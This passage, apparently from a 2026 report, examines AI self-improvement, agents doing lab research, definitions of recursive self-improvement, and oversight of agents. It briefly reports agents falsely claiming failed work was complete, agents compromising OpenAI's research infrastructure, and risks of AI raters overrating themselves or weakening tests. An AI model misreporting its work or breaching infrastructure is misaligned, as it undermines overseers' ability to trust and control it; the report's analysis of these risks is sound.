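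This is the best evidence among these systems that a program can improve its own improver, but it is much weaker evidence that the gains build on one another. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing and ran the mathematics task for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64, hardly more than the 0.63 from the 50-round test. Earlier practice gave them a head start, but hyperagents starting from scratch reached 0.61, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that gains become harder to make at higher scores, and say that they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

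The hyperagents also improved a strong mathematics grader designed by people, raising its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### Other successors and the parts that stay fixed

Even in the main hyperagent experiments, the researchers fixed the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents. Other systems have changed some of these. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, so an agent that scores poorly itself may still be a good parent. The survey also covers Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task.

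Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey of self-improvement research that much of the gain from self-evolving agents so far comes from better engineering rather than from recursive improvement. They also cite a test of skills, which are written procedures, usually paired with code, that an agent can load when needed. Human-written skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, but skills written by language models gave no measurable benefit. Several newer systems try to close this gap by having agents revise skills after seeing how well those work.

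Chen and colleagues also describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes the evaluator along with the agents. A fixed benchmark becomes less useful once agents solve most of it, so a system meant to keep improving would eventually need harder or better tests. Changing the evaluator risks making the tests easier instead.

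## AI agents doing the research work of a lab

Most of what labs called self-improvement in 2026 was less orderly than the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, which each run a single loop with a single evaluator. Researchers give parts of their work to language-model agents, which write code, run experiments and sometimes propose what to try next. People and other agents check the results, and whatever works is used to train a later model. Any improvement appears in that later model, and only if much other work at the lab also succeeds.

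Suppose a researcher suspects that a lab's models are bad at long calculations because their training data contains too few of them. Somebody has to decide that the problem is worth the effort, and somebody has to pick an experiment, such as training two small models on different mixtures of data. Somebody also has to write the code, run it on a cluster of chips, watch for crashes, read off the result and pick the next experiment. Agents do very different shares of these jobs, so it helps to look separately at writing code, running a specified experiment, choosing the next step and choosing the problem.

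Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are describing their own staff using their own products.

### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to the company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that reached production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code, and the code not attributed to Claude includes files generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when also counting scripts and experimental code.

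The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because every line counts equally, needed or not. Evidence for the size of that gain is still largely self-reported. In a March survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

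Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those bugs unfixed, so the estimate doesn't mean that Claude put the company four years ahead.

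Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks engineers give it also rose, reaching 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude grades each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. Corrections are easy to see in a transcript, but a session could still count as a success if it contains a mistake the engineer also missed.

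The quality of the code is harder to establish. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. When Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. People still review code too, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because agents write code faster than people can read it.

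### Running a specified experiment

Anthropic gives each new model it releases code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and every version has to pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

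This is strong evidence that models can outperform people at tasks judged entirely by a timer and a set of checks, but weak evidence of how fast Anthropic can now train Claude. The speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. When AlphaEvolve worked on software that Google's engineers had already tuned, it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

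OpenAI's data comes from its researchers' ordinary work. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It used an AI classifier to judge from session records whether the agent had succeeded, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

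The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, without such help, agents in October completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. One likely reason is that checking a run mostly means reading numbers and noticing when they go wrong, while inference code has to be correct and very fast.

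The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a success rate only for delegated tasks, though its headline could give the impression that agents can do nearly half of all research tasks of this length. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on other tasks may well be lower. Delegation can also hide progress, because if researchers give better agents harder tasks, the success rate will rise by less than the agents' ability.

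Some of OpenAI's other figures measure how much AI its researchers use, not what they get from it. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each day of human work. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, even if the approach it tries fails. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This much use suggests that researchers find the agents useful, though they don't pay for them themselves.

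Failed attempts also take more of researchers' time than they appear to, because somebody has to notice them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 review, describes a test of ten models running in Claude Code in which 641 of the 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A researcher therefore has to check the work even when an agent reports that it is complete.

An agent can do well on benchmarks and still be unable to do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

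### Choosing the next step towards a known score

Anthropic's most striking result on research itself comes from an experiment on supervision. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably train a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured success by how much of a performance gap a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

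The floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that recovered half the gap would bring the strong model to 70%.

Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours, far longer than the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing.

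The agents chose their own experiments and did it well, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents could also always use a score to check whether an idea had worked. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where a lab would want to use it, which suggests that some of the gains in score were specific to the experiment.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on its researchers' own work. It searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, such as chasing the wrong cause of a crash, before getting back on track. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Opus 4.5, from November 2025,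 over the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

This selection favors the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and a model could often win just by suggesting something else. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports in a footnote that the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice.

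Neither figure measures how often a model would beat a researcher over a whole project, because that depends on how often researchers go wrong. If researchers went wrong at one step in ten, and the model's win rate was 64% at those steps and 20% at the rest, its suggestion would be better at about 24% of steps. The test is much better for comparing models with each other, since they all faced the same moments. In that comparison, Claude clearly improved between November and April, at least as judged by another Claude model.

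Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models and people more fairly in *TasteVal*, a benchmark designed to measure *research taste*, or good judgement about what to work on and what to try, separately from coding ability. A model or a person designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human baseline.

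They score a model by comparing how much chip time it and the expert need:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, but even its lower end would put the model slightly ahead of the best human attempt. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

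The rate of improvement depends on how it is measured. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so recent models reach a good result much sooner. But their final results, ignoring how much chip time they used, have doubled at a steady rate since 2023, about every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, whereas a researcher in a lab can ask a model for ideas and reject the bad ones. Even so, the study is direct evidence that people don't always choose experiments better than models do. The best model already chooses better than people on problems with a clear score and a short wait for results.

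### Research questions without a score

Many research questions don't come with a score, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions. Both came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a certain kind of model has drifted from what is expected.

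An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got each question, with $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access. It had six days, including a one-day extension, to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its two papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, so the engineering was not the problem. Nine of the 11 colleagues who gave predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The research team still had to fix one bug in the scaffold, and it asked for a rewrite because the first drafts were unreadable.

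The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Both began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had started from, but soon gave them up after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

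Criticism didn't help the agents much. A second agent reviewed the drafts, never recommended accepting them, and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better experiment. In the terms of Song and colleagues' work on verification, there was a gap between what the model could criticise and what it could produce, but the agents had no good way to use it. Kirgis and colleagues add that the reviewing agent may not have been a good judge. It saw only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

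Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first scaffold is a less likely explanation. Stronger models have come out since, but newer models probably don't fully explain the contrast with TasteVal, where the model received feedback on its performance after each experiment. The agents working on the NeurIPS questions had no such feedback, and they stopped too early.

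### Choosing the problem

In the NeurIPS test, people still supplied the questions. In a lab, somebody also has to decide which questions deserve months of work and thousands of chips. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it in August 2026. That fraction measures what researchers use agents for, not how well the agents would plan. It may also understate the agents' influence, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. OpenAI also says in the post that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

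*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a promising research proposal from a weak one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals. Groups of four experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair a model has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

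The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best on general tests of agents, so skill at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement of proposals.

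There is some reason to think the gap could close. Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how closely each one follows it. A researcher might prefer the proposal that follows the prompt less closely if people would learn more from it.

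The researchers' 77% agreement also depends on discussion and filtering. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time. Discussing their judgements and dropping those they weren't confident about raised this to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised it to 77%. The test therefore covers the cases on which experts find it easiest to agree. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right.

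*IdeaTaste* (2026) scores AI models' research proposals by how closely they match the papers researchers published in 2026. Six models read the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total. They proposed many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

In a blind comparison for the benchmark, experts rated the AI proposals lower than real 2026 papers, especially on their chances of success. They gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. These ratings are again predictions rather than results, but they make it less likely that the models had found good ideas that everyone else had missed.

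### How much the human part matters

Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends, but it doubts that this will hold progress back for long. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appear years apart, and the company thinks most progress between them is incremental. Someone makes a model larger, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again, and Claude does this kind of work well. Even if Claude never develops good research judgement, each researcher will be able to direct far more work than before.

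The second claim seems safe enough. The first may be right too, but it is based on the history of the field, and nobody has measured it. Testing it would require knowing how much of a new model's improvement came from well-specified experiments and how much from decisions to try an unusual approach. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If it depends on it very little, their agents' failures matter less to a lab than they would to a university department.

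Outsiders cannot easily tell from published information how much AI is speeding up the labs' research. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence on this question. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Public tests are also not keeping up well with AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

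A lab is limited by chips as well as judgement, because experiments need computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Its researchers were using agents more, but they also had far more computing power, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

People also decide whether the experiments run at all. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it tightened security. In August, it found preliminary evidence that one of those models, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where researchers could run it. The following week, the computing power going to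 Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, though researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving to other models.

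## Criteria for calling self-improvement autonomous or recursive

AI agents now write most of the code at leading labs, while people still choose the research problems. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and even a single company can use several.

In June 2026, Anthropic used a strict definition of recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's essay as saying that each new Claude could one day be "built by the version before it, without human involvement". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave as one reason for slowing AI development that recursive self-improvement had already begun across the industry, according to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. Under the June definition, this would mean that models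 such as Claude were already building their successors without human involvement. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The words "without human oversight" would be redundant if the term already meant that no people were involved.

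### Four definitions of recursive self-improvement

The loosest definition covers any contribution by AI to the next model. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 event run by the non-profit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and soon realised that its members had to agree on what the term meant. One question was whether it applies when AI speeds up the whole process but people still have to do some steps. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, notes that this already seems true. It has been true to a lesser degree for years, so we can't use the loose definition to identify what changed in 2026.

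A stricter definition requires AI to do most of the work under human supervision, but it is hard to decide what counts as supervision. Conitzer imagines an AI that does everything except approve its proposals, which is left to people. Eventually, people may no longer understand the proposals but approve them anyway because the AI argues that the proposals are safe. He compares these people to a judge deciding bail who may never go against an opaque computer system's "high-risk" label. A researcher who rejects a third of an AI's proposals and one who approves them all are both formally supervising it. To tell them apart, one would need to know how often people reject proposals and how often they are right to do so.

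Under the definition in Anthropic's June essay, an AI has to design and build its successor alone. Conitzer tried this on a small scale as an ordinary user. He asked a model to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without being told how or getting further help. When he asked for improvements, it tested various changes, apparently with some success. The result was still far weaker than the model that built it, which Conitzer attributes largely to the new model's small size. Building a model alone is evidently not hard if the model doesn't have to be good, so his own definition requires each system to create a better one, which then creates a better one still.

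The fourth definition, Chen and colleagues' "open-ended" kind, requires a system to change the method of improvement as well as itself. This requirement is separate from whether the AI works alone. An AI could build its successor without help by running its developers' existing method, unchanged, on more chips. The hyperagents changed part of the method, even though people chose their tasks and scoring.

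### What improves, and who checks it

Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems by what improves and who validates the improvement. The improvement can be to the system's behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator or the research process itself. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change, as when an engineer reads an agent's code before accepting it. With a *human on the loop*, an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the changes, and people audit the results and decide what to release. In a *closed* loop, there is no human review.

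Nearly all of the papers in the survey have a human on the loop. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop that improves its own evaluator the most consequential combination, because such a system changes its own definition of "better". They found few closed loops of any kind. One reason is that language models are bad at correcting their own answers unaided, so almost every newer system that relies on self-criticism ties it to an outside check. Chen and colleagues call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability", which means that a more autonomous system is not always a more advanced one.

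The two axes are better at showing how autonomous a system is than how recursive it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a system that improved its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods would appear in three separate places in their scheme, with nothing to connect them. But a process is recursive only if one gain helps produce the next. Both axes also take the objective as given, so they can't show whether a system is still working towards the right goal.

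*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) classifies systems by which of five things they can change: their weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. Absolute Zero also changes the data, because the model writes its own puzzles, and self-rewarding models change the objective too. Recursive self-improvement means changing all five, and the paper's only examples are Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and theoretical discussions of AGI.

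The scheme fits some systems poorly. It groups AlphaEvolve with systems that can change weights, objective, architecture and code, but AlphaEvolve rewrites the program a user gives it and doesn't change Gemini's weights. A system that can change more parts also doesn't necessarily improve more. AlphaGo Zero changed only its weights and the games it learned from, and it became far better than any person at Go.

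Weston and Foerster, who both work at Meta, include a last category for "metaphorical or rhetorical usage", with question marks under all five parts. Their examples are stories from the media or the industry. Zuckerberg's letter, published earlier the same year, would belong in this category as written, because he doesn't say which part of which system changed.

### The case for keeping people involved

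Weston and Foerster's main argument is that autonomous self-improvement is the wrong goal. They propose *co-improvement*, in which labs train AI specifically to do research with people, and both get better at it. They list the skills this would take, from identifying problems together to analysing errors, and suggest building benchmarks for them, as labs already do for coding.

Proponents of co-improvement, in which people and AI work together to improve AI, expect it to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because people and AI currently have different strengths. Past advances often needed both new data and new methods, which researchers found only after many failed attempts. For example, the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet network together transformed image recognition. Proponents also expect co-improvement to be safer, because people can change course at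 each step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal to the end.

The paper bases its claim about speed on reasoning from history, not on an experiment comparing the two approaches. Other evidence is mixed. In the NeurIPS test, agents failed to answer open-ended research questions, which suggests that people would have had a lot to contribute. But in TasteVal, where each task had a clear score, the best model already chose experiments better than the experts did. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. If checking with a person eventually takes more time than the person's ideas save, the faster approach will no longer be the safer one, and a lab in a race will have to choose between speed and safety. Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so they disagree with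 the labs largely about how to get there.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

"Most of the work" is vague without a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The first task in its closest entry for an AI lab researcher is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything the researcher does.

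Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of over sixty tasks, made for AI labs and grouped into six categories. One category covers operations, such as monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to users. The researchers split a task if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They were especially careful to separate decisions that take research taste, such as whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make them.

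They then rated how far current AI automates each task, on this scale:

| Rating | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work as before |
| 2 | Assists, speeding up or improving parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
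| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Works autonomously from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Ratings of 4 and 5 correspond roughly to the two middle definitions, in which AI does most of the work under supervision or does it alone. But each rating applies to a single task. A lab's agents could do each of sixty tasks alone and still need people to choose the next task, unless that choice is one of the sixty.

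Epoch AI describes its ratings as "quite subjective" and points out that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion. Some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems may not need to write memos for one another if they communicate in other ways. AI might also make progress by a route that doesn't resemble human research, which a list drawn from human jobs would miss. Depending on the definition, an intelligence explosion could begin well before AI automates every task, because AI would already be helping a great deal.

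### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic published a measurement of its own work on this scale. The measurement appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company published its methods so that other labs could make the same measurements.

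The index gives the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at each level of automation, as rated by Claude. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4), up from under 1% in February. 박정환 reports that more than 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3, where Claude does large pieces and people make the decisions.

The share of Anthropic's work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but a moderate improvement in Claude could explain the increase. Work reaches level 4 when a person can approve the whole instead of assembling the parts. If much of the work was just short of that point in February, Claude could have brought it to level 4 without becoming 26 times as useful.

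Using Claude as the rater is an obvious weakness, since a model might overlook its own mistakes or overrate its own contribution. 박정환 writes that before outsiders could verify the index, they would need, among other things, a common method for all labs and a check of the rater by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

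Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only the share of the work that Claude leads, not how important that share is. If deciding which projects get a month of computing power makes up 1% of the work, the index could in principle reach 99% while people still set the direction of all of it.

The index doesn't measure speed either. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time, and the rest took as long as before and had to be done in sequence, the whole would still take 74% of the original time, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or lower, because Claude takes time too and people have to review its work. The index also can't show whether Claude's work made the next Claude better at this kind of work, which is what would make the process recursive.

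According to Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were active at once in August on its most heavily used internal platform alone. Automated monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. With so few human reviews for so many agents, people are on the monitoring loop rather than in it, in the survey's terms. Researchers' reviews of whether a result is any good are separate from this monitoring.

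### Thresholds for ability and for speed

Labs also need definitions for their safety frameworks, which set thresholds for when the company must add safeguards. A threshold can be based on what the AI can do or on how fast research is moving.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used both ability and speed of progress as criteria. A model reached the "High" level if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level was fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise either by an agent that outperformed human research scientists or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

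Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. The acceleration threshold applied when the use of AI had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The automation threshold applied when a model could replace any team at Google that worked on improving AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, also had two thresholds. A model met the lower one if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

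Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk from automated research was low. The argument rested on whether Claude could do an entry-level researcher's job, which the company judged mainly from a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) objected that such a survey provides little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. An ability threshold can miss this speed-up, since Claude might double every researcher's output and still be unable to replace any of them.

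Speed has drawbacks as a criterion too. It can rise because a lab has bought more chips or hired more people, and a lab that has to observe faster progress for several months will learn only afterwards that it has crossed the threshold. An ability test can in principle give earlier warning. METR used both kinds of evidence when it examined Anthropic's research later in the year, and disagreed with the company about how close its July models were to an early warning threshold.

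Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on limits for the models themselves, based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached an agreed milestone. The limits would apply no matter who or what improved the model, which avoids the argument over what counts as recursive. Kaplan is open to the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in response, but he warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. One gap is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without changing its pretraining loss.

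### Six cases compared

The four questions from the start can be answered for most of the systems that people call self-improving.

| Case | What changes | Where the signal comes from | Who approves a change | Whether a gain helps the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The network's weights | Rules of Go | No one during a run | Yes, at Go only; the learning method stays the same |
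| Absolute Zero | The model's weights and its training puzzles | Python | No one during a run | Somewhat, because a better model gets harder puzzles; the training method stays the same |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Coding benchmarks that people chose | The software, which keeps every child that works and can still edit code | Yes, to a degree; better agents were also better editors |
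| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people choose, including part of Gemini's training software | An evaluator that people supply | The evaluator accepts programs; people decide what to do with them | Slightly; it cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Meta's 2025 claim | Code that ranks posts on Facebook | Quality and engagement | Zuckerberg did not say | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's 2026 practice | Code, experiments and the next Claude | Tests, experimental results and people's judgement | People, with help from automated reviewers | Probably, since each Claude helps build the next; the size of the effect is in dispute |

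AlphaGo Zero's training was more autonomous than the research at any lab in the table. No one reviewed the program's moves or approved its new versions during a run, while none of Anthropic's research reached the fully autonomous level on the company's own index. DeepMind could leave the program alone because the rules of Go settled every question that came up during training.

It was not recursive in Yudkowsky's strong sense, however, because its learning method stayed the same as its play improved. DeepMind's researchers had to devise the next method.

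Anthropic's process for improving Claude is far from autonomous, because people choose the problems, judge the results and decide what to train. But it is partly recursive, because Claude writes most of the company's code and runs many of its experiments, and a better Claude can do more of both for the next model. It is hard to measure how much of the improvement is recursive, because new chips and new staff also help with the next model.

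Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured recursion in the Darwin Gödel Machine by repeating the search with the original agent making every edit. A lab could run a similar test by giving some of its teams last year's model for a few months. The comparison would be less controlled, since researchers on different teams have different projects and talk to one another, but it would be more direct evidence of recursion than the share of code that AI writes.

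### Whose self?

"Self" is a strange word for what happens at a company, because the Claude that writes code for its successor doesn't change, and the process depends on thousands of chips and on people who decide what the successor should be. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and argues that what we think a system can do depends on where we draw its boundaries. He points out that a lab's agents are many copies of the same trained model. They need varied input to keep improving, and without it they may converge on the same tasks and ideas. If people supply that variety, leaving them out of the "self" makes the model look more capable than it is.

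Self-improvement can arguably be recursive without any single system modifying itself, because the loop can run through an organisation. Chen and colleagues write that improvement from automated research "compounds across systems, not within one". I. J. Good's argument likewise requires only a machine that can design a better machine, and the first machine can stay unchanged. For example, if Claude helps Anthropic's staff build a better Claude, and they use that one to build the next model sooner, there is feedback.

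This seems right, but it makes the term very broad. A company that designs its computer chips on machines running its older chips also uses its products to improve its products, and few people would call that an intelligence explosion. A lab also has to define the "self" consistently. It can't count its researchers as part of the "self" and then say that the system improved itself without human involvement. If the "self" is only the model, the loop isn't autonomous, because people outside it choose the goals and approve the results. If the "self" is the whole company, the loop may not need outside approval, but then "autonomous" means only that the company runs its own affairs.

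If we draw the boundary around the company, Good's argument depends on how much of each gain comes from using the AI to build the next one. Suppose a lab doubles its chips, hires more researchers and gives them a better model to work with, and then builds its next model in eight months instead of twelve. Only the time saved by the better model is evidence that AI is improving AI. Customers who paid to use that model may also have funded some of the chips, but any business that reinvests its profits gets this kind of feedback.

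## Whether faster AI research feeds on itself

A lab can hand much of its research to AI without moving much faster. Good's intelligence explosion requires a pace that keeps rising, and a lab can speed up without that happening. Reports of self-improvement often treat AI's share of the work as a measure of speed, and treat any speedup as if it must lead to more.

### Share and speed

Suppose AI does a share f of a lab's work s times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. If the tasks follow one another, research speeds up by a factor of

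speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's work in August 2026. If Claude's part took no time, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast, which is the upper limit. If Claude did its part four times as fast as people, the whole would go 1.24 times as fast.

Completely automating half the work can at most double the pace of research, while going from 90% to 95% automated raises the maximum from 10 times the original pace to 20 times. AI's share of a lab's work could therefore grow a long way with little effect on the pace of research, and then automating a few more tasks could speed it up a great deal.

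The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but when code becomes easier to produce, researchers run experiments they would have skipped and fix bugs they would have left alone. The extra work raises AI's share of the total without making the original tasks any faster.

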